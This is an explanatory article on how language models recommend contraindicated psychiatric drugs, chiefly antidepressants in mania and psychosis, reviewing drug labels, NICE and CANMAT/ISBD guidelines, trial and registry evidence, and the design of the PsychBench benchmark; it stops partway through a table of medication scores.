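# Contraindicated drug recommendations by language models in psychiatry: antidepressants in mania and psychosis, and related errors

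## Mania, psychosis, antidepressants and the meaning of contraindication

Doctors, patients and relatives now ask language models about psychiatric drugs, and the models sometimes recommend a drug that is dangerous in the patient's current state. The standard example is an antidepressant for someone who is manic. Models also fail to account for side effects, and they recommend harmful drug combinations, treatments that have already failed, and more treatment than the illness requires.

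In an invented case, a 34-year-old man arrives in hospital after nine days of mania. He sleeps two hours a night, talks without pause, has emptied his savings account, and is certain that the government has chosen him to run the railways. He currently takes no medication. His medical record covers six years and mostly concerns depression. He has had three depressive episodes, the last of which resolved while he was taking sertraline, a widely used antidepressant. The doctor on duty gives the whole record to a language model and asks which drug to start, and the model recommends 50 mg of sertraline a day.

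The man is manic this week, and an antidepressant has no established use against mania and may make it worse. Sertraline 50 mg would be a sensible answer if he were depressed, because sertraline treats depression, 50 mg is the normal starting dose, and the drug has helped him before.

### The states and the drugs

Mania is a period of abnormally elevated or irritable mood and high energy, with little sleep and risky behaviour, severe enough to disrupt a person's life. Hypomania is the milder form, and people often don't mention it because they felt well at the time. NICE, the institute that writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, therefore advises doctors in primary care to ask every adult with depression about past periods of overactivity or disinhibited behaviour, and to consider a specialist referral if a period lasted four days or more.

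Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, as in delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations. The man's belief about the railways is a delusion, so he is psychotic as well as manic. Psychosis also occurs in schizophrenia, a long-term illness in which delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking are central. It occurs in psychotic depression too, where a severely depressed person may believe that they have no money left or that their organs are rotting.

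Bipolar disorder involves episodes of mania or hypomania and, usually, depression. Clinicians diagnose bipolar I when a person has had a full manic episode, and bipolar II when they have had hypomania and depression but never mania. The man in the case has bipolar I, though nobody could have known it until last week. Until then he had shown only depression, so his record looks like that of a person with ordinary depression.

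Antidepressants include the selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), such as sertraline and fluoxetine, and the older monoamine oxidase inhibitors (MAOIs). Mood stabilisers, such as lithium and valproate, treat or prevent the episodes of bipolar disorder. Antipsychotics include haloperidol, olanzapine, quetiapine and risperidone. A drug's class name is not a reliable guide to what it treats. For example, antipsychotics treat mania whether or not the patient is psychotic, and some also treat bipolar depression.

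Psychosis does not always rule out an antidepressant. Psychiatrists commonly treat psychotic depression with an antidepressant and an antipsychotic together, so a model that recommends this combination is not making an error. In schizophrenia, the antipsychotic is the main treatment, and an SSRI carries some risk. The UK prescribing information for sertraline, emc's *Sertraline 50mg film-coated Tablets* (2025), cautions that psychotic symptoms might get worse.

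### Why the diagnosis is not enough

A person with bipolar disorder needs different drugs at different times. The table compares NICE's advice with the *CANMAT/ISBD 2018 Bipolar Guidelines*, by a Canadian network of mood specialists and the International Society for Bipolar Disorders. The NICE entries for mania and depression apply to patients who are not yet taking a drug for bipolar disorder.

| Present state | NICE | *CANMAT/ISBD 2018 Bipolar Guidelines* |
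|---|---|---|
| Manic | Haloperidol, olanzapine, quetiapine or risperidone | Lithium, quetiapine, divalproex (a form of valproate), asenapine, aripiprazole, paliperidone, risperidone or cariprazine, alone or in combination |
| Depressed (moderate or severe in NICE, bipolar I in CANMAT/ISBD) | Fluoxetine with olanzapine, or quetiapine alone | Quetiapine, lamotrigine, lithium or lurasidone, alone or in combination |
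| Well, preventing relapse | Lithium first | In general, continue what worked in the acute episode, with exceptions such as antidepressants |

Lamotrigine is among the first choices for bipolar I depression in the Canadian and international guideline. NICE also allows it for this use, but tells doctors not to offer it for mania. NICE's advice on fluoxetine also depends on the phase of illness. It recommends fluoxetine with olanzapine for bipolar depression. If a patient becomes manic while taking an antidepressant without other drugs, NICE advises the doctor to consider stopping the antidepressant and to offer an antipsychotic whether or not the antidepressant is stopped. The diagnosis is the same in both phases, which may be only weeks apart. When manic and depressive symptoms occur together, in a mixed state, NICE advises doctors to treat the patient as manic and watch for depression.

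Treatment also depends on what the patient already takes. Under NICE's guideline, if a manic patient is on lithium, the doctor first checks the patient's blood lithium level before prescribing an antipsychotic.

Quetiapine is in both columns for mania and both for depression, so a model that answered "quetiapine" to every question about bipolar disorder would often be right without taking the patient's state into account. A correct answer is therefore only weak evidence that the model has distinguished mania from depression, while a wrong answer such as sertraline is more informative.

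### Four meanings of "should not be given"

Clinicians call a feature of the patient a contraindication if it rules a drug out (an absolute contraindication) or weighs strongly against it (a relative one). In practice, "contraindicated" can refer to a labelled contraindication, a labelled warning, a guideline's advice, or an expert's opinion, and these differ a good deal in how firm they are.

The narrowest kind of contraindication is one listed on a drug's label. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a label for each prescription drug, with a section headed "Contraindications". In that section, the FDA's *ZOLOFT (sertraline hydrochloride) tablets, for oral use* (2023), the label for a brand of sertraline, lists patients who take an MAOI or stopped one within the past 14 days, who take the antipsychotic pimozide, or who have a known allergy to sertraline. For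 the liquid form, it adds patients who take disulfiram, a drug for alcohol dependence, because the liquid contains alcohol.

The rule about MAOIs shows what kind of risk counts as a contraindication. An SSRI slows the removal of serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells, and an MAOI slows its breakdown. Together they can cause serotonin syndrome, with agitation, fever, rigid muscles, seizures and sometimes death. Because the risk continues after the last dose, a patient must wait 14 days after stopping sertraline before starting an MAOI. Fluoxetine leaves the body slowly, and FDA's *PROZAC (fluoxetine capsules) for oral use* (2023) sets the wait at five weeks. The antibiotic linezolid also acts as an MAOI, so a prescription unrelated to psychiatry can cause the same interaction. To avoid this error, a model needs the patient's full drug list, with dates.

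Both labels cover mania under "Warnings and Precautions" rather than in the preceding section, "Contraindications". According to the sertraline label, treating a depressive episode with an antidepressant may bring on a manic or mixed episode in a patient with bipolar disorder, and prescribers should screen for a personal or family history of bipolar disorder, mania or hypomania before the first dose. Psychiatrists call a change from depression to mania or hypomania a mood switch. Copies of the labels online in 2026, PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Zoloft* and Guideline Central's *Fluoxetine hydrochloride (Prozac) Drug Information*, also list mania under "Warnings and Precautions".

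The wording in the FDA label for fluoxetine is more tentative, describing the risk of a switch when an antidepressant is given alone as "generally believed (though not established in controlled trials)". In US depression trials, 0.1% of patients became manic or hypomanic on fluoxetine and 0.1% did on placebo. In trials for obsessive compulsive disorder, 0.8% did on fluoxetine and none did on placebo. The figure for sertraline is 0.4% of treated patients, but those trials generally excluded people with bipolar disorder, so it helps little in judging the risk to the man in the invented case. In trials and registries that did include people with bipolar disorder, results have differed between groups of patients.

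Both warnings concern depressed patients who might become manic. Neither covers starting the drug in a patient who is already manic, presumably because the FDA has not approved it for mania. A drug that is not approved for a use is not necessarily contraindicated for it. Fluoxetine alone is "not indicated" for depression in bipolar I, which means that the FDA has not approved that use. Doctors often prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. NICE recommends fluoxetine with olanzapine for bipolar depression, while noting that this was an unapproved but common use of fluoxetine in the UK when it wrote the advice in 2014.

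British prescribing information is more direct about mania. According to the emc text, doctors should stop sertraline in any patient who enters a manic phase. This instruction comes under warnings, though, and the list of contraindications has only allergy, MAOIs and pimozide. Ireland's health service uses the word more broadly. The HSE's *Prescribing Tips and Tools for Sertraline for the Treatment of Depression* (2021), a sheet for prescribers, lists "Manic phase of bipolar disorder" under "Contraindications", along with unstable epilepsy and severe liver disease. The sheet's stated source is the official product summary for a brand of sertraline. In emc's summary all three come under warnings or dosing advice, so the HSE seems to have put every "do not use" under one heading. That is reasonable for a busy doctor, but using the sheet to define contraindications changes the count of a model's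 errors.

Guideline advice has no regulatory force, but it addresses the clinical situation far more directly than a label does. In NICE guidelines, "offer" is stronger than "consider", and "do not offer" plainly advises against a treatment. The advice to "consider stopping" an antidepressant in mania is therefore fairly mild, but NICE's list of drugs to start in mania contains no antidepressant. According to *The CANMAT and ISBD Guidelines for the Treatment of Bipolar Disorder* (2023), an update of the 2018 work, the panel considered the risk of a switch when ranking drugs, along with efficacy, clinical experience, safety and tolerability, so an effective drug can still rank low.

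The last of these is expert opinion. Researchers give psychiatrists a vignette, a short written patient case, and ask which drugs would be good choices and which would be poor ones. They then score a model against the psychiatrists' answers. A "poor choice" in such a study may be a drug that would endanger the patient or merely one the experts would not have picked, and another panel might judge the same drugs differently.

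The sertraline recommendation in the invented case does not violate any contraindication on the US label. It does conflict with the label's warning, the British instruction to stop the drug in mania, and guideline advice, and almost any panel of psychiatrists would probably call it poor. Clinicians could fairly call the drug contraindicated here, even though the US label does not. A safety program that checked only the "Contraindications" section of that label would therefore not flag the recommendation.

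### Other ways to choose the wrong drug

PsychBench, a test built on hospital records, has a category called "conflict with the current condition" that covers the error in the opening case. A model can make other errors even when it correctly identifies the patient's state.

A model may ignore side effects. For example, it might recommend valproate for a 28-year-old woman with mania. Valproate works against mania, and divalproex, a form of valproate, is on the 2018 first-line list. But it can cause malformations and developmental disorders in a child exposed to it in the womb. Under the UK regulator's rules, which NICE repeats, no man or woman under 55 should start valproate unless two specialists independently agree that no other treatment is effective and tolerated, or that the reproductive risks do not apply. An answer that matches the 2018 guideline may therefore break a British safety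 rule in 2026, so anyone scoring the model has to specify the country and date first.

Drug combinations other than SSRIs with MAOIs can also be harmful. For example, a chatbot might suggest ibuprofen for back pain to a patient who is stable on lithium. Ibuprofen and related painkillers can slow the kidneys' removal of lithium, which is poisonous at levels not far above the effective ones. NICE advises doctors to warn people on lithium against buying these painkillers over the counter.

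Disregard of earlier treatment is easiest to see when a drug has failed. For example, a model recommends olanzapine for a patient whose record shows that two months at the maximum dose brought no benefit. NICE's assessment includes finding out what has and has not worked before, and previous response affects its choice of drug in both mania and bipolar depression. In the opening case, however, a model could go wrong by giving great weight to treatment history, because sertraline worked for the man when he was in a different state.

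Overtreatment means recommending more drugs, or stronger treatment, than the patient's condition calls for. An example is starting two antipsychotics together in a first episode of mania. NICE advises against regularly combining antipsychotics except for short periods, such as when switching from one to the other. For mania, it recommends trying one antipsychotic, then a different one, then adding lithium. But the 2018 guideline includes combinations among its first-line treatments for mania, so a scorer who marks every two-drug answer as overtreatment would count some first-line treatments as errors.

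### How a model comes to recommend a drug

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far, based on patterns in its training text. It does not check the patient's details against a table of drug interactions unless developers connect it to other software. The input may be a whole hospital record, a vignette or a single typed question, and the output may be one drug, a ranked list or general advice. One plausible explanation for the sertraline answer is that six years of notes on depression influenced the model more than one admission note on mania, but the answer alone is not enough to confirm this.

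The wording of a query also affects the response, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a guide for primary care doctors from the psychiatric consultation service at Massachusetts General Hospital. The guide cites a review of studies on chatbots that give health advice. In 136 of those studies, over 99% of the total, the researchers did not describe how they had designed and tested their questions, so it is hard to tell how much the results depended on the wording.

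The same guide separates tools for clinicians from tools that patients use directly, mostly without clinical oversight. The difference affects how much information the model gets. In one of the guide's examples, ChatGPT received the case of a woman who had recently given birth, with insomnia, mood changes and thoughts of harming her baby. It recommended better sleep habits, support and a "safety assessment", but mentioned neither postpartum depression nor psychosis, even though the symptoms were all in the case description. A relative's question may contain much less. If the sister of the man in the opening case asks a chatbot whether he should go back on sertraline, since it helped last time and he is hardly sleeping, the only sign of mania in her question is the lack of sleep, which is also a common symptom of depression. A careful doctor would ask her how he seems during the day.

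## Clinical trials and registries on antidepressants in bipolar disorder and psychosis

Psychiatrists have argued since the 1950s about whether antidepressants bring on mania in people with bipolar disorder. Nearly all the research is on patients who are depressed when treatment starts. Psychiatrists disagree much less about patients who are already manic, like the man in the opening case.

### Current mania

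Nobody has measured how much harm sertraline does to a manic patient. *The International Society for Bipolar Disorders (ISBD) Task Force Report* (2013) found no controlled trials of antidepressants added to other treatment during manic, hypomanic or mixed episodes. It also notes that there is no evidence of benefit in these states, and it grades the research on this question D, the lowest of its four grades.

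Even if sertraline did no direct harm, giving it alone to a manic patient would delay the use of a drug that treats mania.

Many manic patients still take antidepressants. The task force cites an observational study in which 21.9% of 2,416 manic patients were taking one at the start. It also cites US insurance records of 2,126 people with bipolar I who had recently had a manic or mixed episode. About a third received an antidepressant, and they returned to hospital more often over the next 12 months than those who did not. This does not prove that the drugs caused the readmissions, since doctors may have prescribed them to the patients with the most troublesome illness.

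Guidelines favour stopping antidepressants in mania but differ in how strongly they recommend it. *The CANMAT and ISBD Guidelines for the Treatment of Bipolar Disorder* tell doctors to stop them in the first step of treating acute mania, before choosing an antimanic drug. NICE is less firm, advising doctors to "consider stopping" them. GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, gives the same advice as NICE for patients who become manic while taking both an antidepressant and a mood stabiliser.

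The Canadian and international panel also lists drugs it does not recommend for mania, including lamotrigine, gabapentin and topiramate. Antidepressants are not on the list because the panel required good evidence that a drug does not work, and there can be no such evidence without trials. Checking a model's recommendations against the list would therefore miss the sertraline error, as would checking them against the US label's contraindications.

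### Bipolar depression with a mood stabiliser

Most of the dispute is about treating depression, which is also when doctors most often prescribe antidepressants. *Effectiveness of adjunctive antidepressant treatment for bipolar depression* (Sachs, Nierenberg, Calabrese and colleagues, 2007) reports one of the largest trials, which was part of STEP-BD, a US research programme on bipolar disorder. The trial randomly assigned 366 depressed patients to receive a mood stabiliser plus either an antidepressant or placebo for up to 26 weeks. The antidepressant was either paroxetine, an SSRI, or bupropion, which acts on dopamine and noradrenaline instead of serotonin.

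The main outcome was durable recovery, defined as eight consecutive weeks of normal mood. In the antidepressant group, 23.5% of patients reached it, compared with 27.3% on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ISBD task force gives the rates of mood switch as 10.1% with an antidepressant and 10.7% without. Adding an antidepressant therefore had no detectable benefit or harm in this trial. The placebo rate also shows that about one patient in ten switched without taking an antidepressant.

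A later trial, *Duration of Adjunctive Antidepressant Maintenance in Bipolar I Depression* (Yatham, Arumugham, Kesavan and colleagues, 2023), examined how long to continue an antidepressant that seems to have worked. It enrolled 177 people with bipolar I whose depression had recently lifted and who were taking escitalopram (an SSRI) or bupropion on top of their other treatment. Ninety continued the antidepressant for 52 weeks, and 87 switched to placebo after eight weeks.

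| Event within 52 weeks | Continued for 52 weeks | Placebo after 8 weeks | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mood episode | 31% | 46% | 0.68 (0.43 to 1.10) |
| Mania or hypomania | 12% | 6% | 2.28 (0.86 to 6.08) |
| Depression | 17% | 40% | 0.43 (0.25 to 0.75) |

A hazard ratio compares the rate of an event in two groups, and 1 means no difference. The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for any mood episode, the trial's main measure, includes 1, so the trial did not show a clear difference between the groups. The investigators stopped the trial early because of slow recruitment and a lack of money, which reduced its power to detect a difference.

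Twenty fewer patients became depressed again on the longer treatment, but six more became manic or hypomanic, although the numbers for mania are too small to be conclusive. A psychiatrist could reasonably accept that trade-off for some patients but not others, since a manic episode can lead someone to lose a job or a marriage. Most of the patients had already recovered on an antidepressant during an earlier phase of the trial, so the trial probably under-represented people who become manic soon after starting one.

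### Bipolar depression without a mood stabiliser

Fewer trials have tested an antidepressant alone. The largest that the task force found, EMBOLDEN II, compared paroxetine, quetiapine and placebo in 740 depressed patients with bipolar I or II. Quetiapine relieved depression better than placebo, but paroxetine did not. Paroxetine also did not cause more switches than placebo, but every patient on it took a moderate dose of 20 mg, which limits conclusions about its benefits and risks.

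The best-known evidence of harm comes from Sweden, where researchers linked national records of diagnoses and dispensed drugs. They selected patients with bipolar disorder who started an antidepressant after at least a year without collecting one, and compared each patient's nine months before the first prescription with the nine months after it. Because each patient is compared only with themselves, differences between patients in genes, upbringing or general severity of illness do not affect the result.

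Among the 1,117 patients who took no mood stabiliser, the rate of mania in the first three months on an antidepressant was nearly three times the rate before they started it (hazard ratio 2.83, confidence interval 1.12 to 7.19). Among the 1,641 who already took lithium, valproate or lamotrigine, the rate did not rise in the first three months (0.79, 0.54 to 1.15), and from the third to the ninth month it was lower than before they started the antidepressant (0.63, 0.42 to 0.93).

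This is the main support for the idea that a mood stabiliser makes an antidepressant safe, but it has weaknesses. The confidence interval for patients without a mood stabiliser is very wide, from a slight increase in mania to a sevenfold one. The researchers counted only those three drugs as mood stabilisers, so a patient taking an antipsychotic could still fall into the "antidepressant alone" group. They could not separate bipolar I from bipolar II, and they missed any hypomania that never led to specialist care. A within-person comparison also cannot control for things that change over time. People start antidepressants when they are depressed, and in bipolar disorder mania may follow depression without any drug. But that should have raised the rate of mania in both groups, and it rose only in patients without a mood stabiliser.

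Rohde, Østergaard and Jefsen (2024) found a different result in Danish registers. For *A Nationwide Target Trial Emulation Assessing the Risk of Antidepressant-Induced Mania*, they specified a hypothetical trial, sorted real patients into its two arms, and adjusted for differences between them. The study included 979 patients who had just left hospital after an episode of bipolar depression, of whom 358 received an antidepressant. Over the following year, the hazard ratio for mania with antidepressant treatment was 1.08 overall (0.72 to 1.61). It was 1.16 (0.65 to 2.07) in patients without a mood stabiliser, and almost identical in those who had one. The researchers concluded that the risk is negligible.

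In *Antidepressants and Bipolar Disorder*, an editorial on the study, Gottlieb and Young (2024) accept the method but find the conclusion too broad. The Danish team excluded anyone readmitted within two weeks of discharge, so the data cannot show whether antidepressants cause mania very quickly. The records also did not distinguish bipolar I from bipolar II, and a sample with many bipolar II patients would produce few switches to mania. Gottlieb and Young argue that the advice against prescribing an antidepressant alone in bipolar I should stand.

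The Swedish and Danish results are also closer than their headline findings suggest. Their intervals for patients without a mood stabiliser overlap from about 1.1 to 2.1, so a modest increase in risk would be compatible with both. The Swedish result covers three months and the Danish one covers a year, and a short-lived rise just after the first dose would show up much more clearly over three months.

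*Risk of Switch to Mania/Hypomania in Bipolar Depressive Patients Treated with Antidepressants* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, used the records of 122,843 patients in the United States, Germany, France and China. After patients were matched on their characteristics, the risk of a switch over two years was almost the same with antidepressants as without (hazard ratio 1.04, 0.96 to 1.13). Before matching, however, 70.5% of the patients on antidepressants also took an antipsychotic, compared with 20.7% of the others, and 51.0% took a mood stabiliser, compared with 14.8%. The overall result therefore mostly describes antidepressants given with drugs that suppress mania, and offers little reassurance about antidepressants taken alone. The study also compared antidepressants alone with these combinations, but the confidence interval (0.38 to 1.25) was too wide to show whether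 the second drug matters.

### Why the results differ

Published switch rates vary widely. NeuRA's *All antidepressants* (2019), a summary by an Australian research institute, reports a pooled estimate from Fornaro and colleagues that about 19% of people with bipolar depression who take antidepressants switch. In Feng's data, 5.6% of patients on antidepressants switched. *Antidepressant Treatment and Manic Switch in Bipolar I Disorder*, which followed 1,004 people after their first depressive episode, found rates of 46.2% with antidepressants and 33.1% without.

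Switch rates differ between studies partly because the studies enrol different patients. Feng and colleagues point out that many antidepressant trials exclude people who misuse drugs or have been in hospital for mania, and that these people are the most likely to switch. Registries include them. The study with the 46.2% rate included only patients with bipolar I, who switch more often than those with bipolar II. The ISBD task force cites a pooled analysis of 13 studies in which bipolar I patients on antidepressants had 1.78 times the switch rate of bipolar II patients.

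In registries, unlike in randomised trials, doctors choose the treatment, and they give mood stabilisers to patients who have had more mania. In the Swedish data, patients on a mood stabiliser and an antidepressant had between 2.4 and 6.8 times as much mania as those on an antidepressant alone, depending on the period. A simple comparison of the two groups would have made the mood stabiliser look dangerous. This confounding by indication may be why some earlier reviews found no protective effect of mood stabilisers.

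Studies also differ in what they count. A trial with regular interviews will detect a week of mild hypomania, but a registry records only episodes that bring someone to a doctor. A raw switch rate such as 19% also includes people who would have become manic without the drug. For this reason the ISBD prefers the term "treatment-emergent affective switch", which describes the timing without implying a cause.

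The risk of a mood switch also depends on the antidepressant. In an early pooled analysis that the task force cites, 11.2% of patients switched while taking tricyclics and related older drugs, compared with 3.7% on SSRIs and 4.2% on placebo. In a year-long trial in which all patients also took mood stabilisers, 29% switched on venlafaxine, which acts on both serotonin and noradrenaline, compared with 9% on sertraline and 10% on bupropion. Venlafaxine is therefore a riskier recommendation for bipolar depression than sertraline, although a scorer could mark a model's suggestion of either drug simply as "antidepressant".

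### How experts turn this into advice

The ISBD task force reached its recommendations by repeated anonymous voting, keeping only statements that at least 80% of members rated essential or important. Twelve of the original 25 met this threshold. Among other things, the task force recommends avoiding an antidepressant alone in bipolar I, avoiding antidepressants in mixed states, and discouraging them in patients who have previously become manic on one. It allows an antidepressant alongside a mood stabiliser for bipolar depression if the patient has previously responded well to an antidepressant. The task force acknowledged that its evidence was weak and called the protective effect of mood stabilisers unproven.

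Under these rules, sertraline is wrong for the man in the opening case this week. But if he becomes depressed next spring while taking lithium, his earlier response to sertraline counts in its favour, provided that the drug did not set off his mania.

*The CANMAT and ISBD Guidelines for the Treatment of Bipolar Disorder* has a similar ranking for bipolar I depression. It lists an SSRI or bupropion, added to other treatment, as a second-line choice for patients in whom the first-line drugs have failed. Antidepressants alone are "not recommended". Olanzapine with fluoxetine is also second-line, whereas NICE lists it among its first choices, so the ranking of even the best-supported combination depends on which guideline a scorer uses.

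More recent work is more reassuring about antidepressants added to other drugs than about antidepressants alone. Oliva, De Prisco and colleagues (2025), in *Switch to mania after acute antidepressant treatment for bipolar depression*, pooled the randomised trials and concluded that antidepressants remain an option, particularly when added to other drugs. They had less data on antidepressants alone, and their overall confidence in the evidence was low. Eduard Vieta, one of the lead authors, had also assembled the ISBD task force. In Hospital Clínic Barcelona's *A study led by the Clínic-IDIBAPS concludes that antidepressants may be safe*, he says that most antidepressants do not significantly raise the risk of a switch to mania, especially when doctors use them appropriately and often with mood stabilisers. The narrative review *Neurobiology of Treatment-Emergent Mania Associated with Antidepressant*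 advises against antidepressants alone, especially in bipolar I.

Researchers disagree just as much about whether the drugs help. Vázquez and Baldessarini (2025), in *Antidepressants in the treatment of bipolar depression*, judge that antidepressants probably do help, possibly as much as in ordinary depression. Gottlieb and Young cite a pooled analysis of 19 studies that found no clinically meaningful improvement from adding an antidepressant. A model's suggestion of an SSRI with lithium for bipolar depression is therefore disputed, but the evidence doesn't justify calling it dangerous.

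### Psychotic depression

Up to 45% of older inpatients with major depression have psychotic features. The usual drug treatment for psychotic depression is an antidepressant with an antipsychotic. *Sustaining remission of psychotic depression*, the published plan for the STOP-PD II trial, says that expert guidelines recommend this combination for acute episodes and that pooled trial results support them. Electroconvulsive therapy also works.

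The STOP-PD trials used sertraline, which would be a mistake in mania. *Genome-wide analysis suggests the importance of vascular processes and neuroinflammation*, a later genetic study that drew on STOP-PD II, reports that patients aged 18 to 85 first took sertraline (target 150 to 200 mg a day) and olanzapine (target 15 to 20 mg a day) for up to 12 weeks. Those who recovered then entered a 36-week randomised comparison of sertraline plus olanzapine with sertraline plus placebo.

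Patients in both groups took the antidepressant sertraline throughout. The researchers were testing whether the antipsychotic could be withdrawn safely, because it has serious side effects in long-term use. A language model that recommended against sertraline because these patients were psychotic would be excluding the one drug they all kept taking.

STOP-PD covered only unipolar depression, meaning depression in people with no history of mania or hypomania. Patients with bipolar disorder can also have delusions while depressed, and the trial's results do not show that sertraline is safe for them. The model therefore has to check for a history of mania as well as current psychosis.

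### Schizophrenia with depressive symptoms

People with schizophrenia may become depressed. Many also have negative symptoms, such as loss of motivation, flat emotion and little speech, which can be hard to tell from depression. Doctors often add an antidepressant to the antipsychotic to treat either. Most of the pooled evidence on this practice concerns negative symptoms, so it supports using antidepressants for depression in schizophrenia only indirectly.

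Helfer and colleagues (2016) pooled trials of this combination and found a small benefit for negative symptoms, according to the European Psychiatric Association's *EPA guidance on treatment of negative symptoms in schizophrenia*. The standardised mean difference was −0.30 (interval −0.44 to −0.16), meaning that average symptom scores were 0.30 standard deviations lower with the drug than with placebo. A standard deviation measures how widely patients' scores spread. The benefit was larger, at −0.58, in trials that required patients to have a minimum level of negative symptoms at the start.

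The main safety question is whether the antidepressant worsens delusions and hallucinations, as the British prescribing information for sertraline warns it might. *Efficacy and safety of antidepressant augmentation of antipsychotics in schizophrenia* (Galling and Correll, 2018) examined 48 trials with 2,192 patients. Total symptoms fell more with an antidepressant than with placebo (−0.36), mainly because negative symptoms improved. A general worsening of psychosis would have raised that total. In a smaller study of treatment-resistant patients, *Effects of low-dose combined olanzapine and sertraline on negative and depressive symptoms*, average scores for delusions and related symptoms fell between weeks 4 and 24 from 17.5 to 9.1 in patients on both drugs and from 18.6 to 10.6 in patients on olanzapine alone.

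These patients were all taking an antipsychotic, so the results don't support using an antidepressant instead of one. The trials in Galling and Correll's analysis were also short, about ten weeks on average. The benefit may be smaller than it first appeared. *Efficacy of adjunctive antidepressants in treating negative symptoms of schizophrenia*, a 2025 analysis with stricter inclusion criteria, covered 15 articles and 655 patients. Only mirtazapine and duloxetine did better than placebo, and the mirtazapine result came from just 48 people.

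### Which recommendations are errors

The table applies this evidence to answers a model might give. An "error" here is an answer that conflicts with guideline advice or standard treatment, whether or not anyone has measured the harm.

| Patient's present state | Model's recommendation | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Manic or mixed | Start an antidepressant | Clear error, with or without a second drug |
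| Manic | Continue an existing antidepressant | Error under the Canadian and international guideline; British advice leaves more discretion |
| Depressed, bipolar I | Antidepressant alone | Error under current guidelines, though studies disagree about the size of the risk |
| Depressed, bipolar I | SSRI or bupropion with a mood stabiliser | Acceptable after first-line drugs have failed; benefit disputed |
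| Depressed, bipolar II | SSRI alone | Disputed; switches seem less common than in bipolar I |
| Psychotic depression, no history of mania | Antidepressant with an antipsychotic | Recommended treatment |
| Psychotic depression, no history of mania | Antidepressant alone | Incomplete, because the antipsychotic is missing |
| Schizophrenia with depressive or negative symptoms | Antidepressant added to an antipsychotic | Reasonable; benefit probably small |
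| Schizophrenia with depressive or negative symptoms | Antidepressant instead of an antipsychotic | Clear error |

In several rows, whether a recommendation is an error depends on a second drug, which the model may not mention because the patient already takes it. For example, "Start sertraline" is a defensible answer for a depressed bipolar I patient on lithium whose first-line treatments have failed, but an error if the same patient takes no medication. Anyone scoring the answer needs the patient's current drug list as well as the diagnosis.

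A rule that stops a model from recommending antidepressants for any psychotic patient would catch the error in the opening case, since the man has a delusion. But it would miss the same error in a manic patient without delusions, and it would block the recommended drug treatment for a severely depressed woman who believes that her organs are rotting.

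## Tests on real hospital records: PsychBench

In *PsychBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models 300 hospital records and asked them to choose drugs. Such records usually cover the patient's present state, current drugs and earlier episodes, along with much older information that no longer applies. The models' most common errors were treatments that conflicted with the patient's current condition, often an antidepressant for someone with pronounced manic or psychotic symptoms.

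The researchers, mainly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Beijing Anding Hospital, posted the paper as a preprint on 28 February 2025 and revised it on 18 June. The preprint's online entry lists the authors in a different order, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025). PsychBench has five tasks: summarising a record, making a diagnosis, ruling out similar illnesses, recommending drugs, and answering questions about a long hospital stay. The drug task provides the evidence on antidepressants, and the diagnosis task gives some clues to the cause. The paper also includes a study of 60 psychiatrists working with and without a model's advice.

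### The patients

PsychBench uses the records of 100 inpatients from each of three psychiatric hospitals, in Beijing, Wuhu (central China) and Dali (south-west China). All the patients were admitted after 2022. The diagnoses follow ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases.

| Diagnosis | Beijing | Wuhu | Dali | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 20 | 45 | 7 | 72 |
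| Manic episode | 20 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Bipolar disorder | 20 | 15 | 6 | 41 |
| Depressive episode | 20 | 23 | 33 | 76 |
| Recurrent depression | 20 | 15 | 11 | 46 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 43 | 43 |

ICD-10 uses "manic episode" for mania or hypomania in someone with no earlier mood episode. The man in the opening case has been depressed before, so he would fall under bipolar disorder. The bipolar disorder row combines patients who were manic on admission with patients who were depressed, and PsychBench does not report how many there were of each. There were therefore at least 22 manic patients and probably no more than 63. Of the 22, 20 came from one hospital.

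Another 122 patients had depression, for which an antidepressant is usually a reasonable suggestion. A model that recommended antidepressants too readily would often be right about these patients, and its errors in the much smaller manic group would lower its average score only slightly.

Wang and colleagues write that they followed each hospital's own mix of diagnoses, but the Beijing sample has exactly 20 patients in each of five groups, which looks like deliberate balancing. Balancing may have given the test more manic patients, but error rates across all 300 patients would not carry over to an ordinary ward. The team calculated that it needed at least 86 patients to detect a medium-sized difference. That calculation does not show whether 22 manic patients are enough to measure how often a dangerous error occurs.

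### The task and the reference answer

For each patient, the model received the history of the present illness, past treatment, family history, and the results of the first examinations and tests after admission. The prompt listed 34 common psychiatric drugs, with instructions to choose from the list, rank and explain the choices, and mention any drugs to be taken together. It also stressed drug interactions and side effects.

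This task is easier than prescribing from scratch because the list contained every drug in the reference answers and the prompt reminded the model about safety. A chatbot user who types a short question provides no such list or reminder.

The 16 models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 12 Chinese systems, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and ERNIE. They date from 2023 and 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a current model makes these errors. The problems with the scoring method apply equally to newer models.

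The reference answer for each patient was the medication the doctor prescribed at discharge. The advantage of using this is that the psychiatrist had treated the patient and seen how the illness responded. Wang and colleagues say these drugs had proved effective, and acknowledge that other answers could also be right. But a discharge prescription only shows what the patient was taking on leaving, and if that was three drugs, it doesn't show which of them helped.

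The timing also differs, since the model is given information from admission and the reference answer dates from discharge, which may be weeks later. Suppose a manic patient takes haloperidol for the first two weeks and goes home on lithium alone. A model that recommended haloperidol, a standard choice for mania, would get no credit. The discharge drugs are therefore an imperfect guide to what a patient should start at admission, which is what matters when judging an antidepressant recommendation in mania.

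Discharge prescriptions also reflect local practice. Women made up 213 of the 300 patients, and the median ages at the three hospitals were between 26 and 39. If a doctor sent a young woman home on valproate, the scoring would count it as correct for her, although British rules would nearly always prevent a new prescription. All the records are Chinese, and the team says its findings may not apply elsewhere.

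### The three medication scores

Let M be the set of drugs the model recommends and R the set in the reference answer. M ∩ R is the set of drugs that appear in both, and n() is the number of drugs in a set. PsychBench calculates three scores for each patient and averages them.

| Score | Formula | Average of 16 models | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice alignment | 1 if the first drug in each list is the same, otherwise 0 | 10.64% | 15.67% (Hunyuan-lite) |
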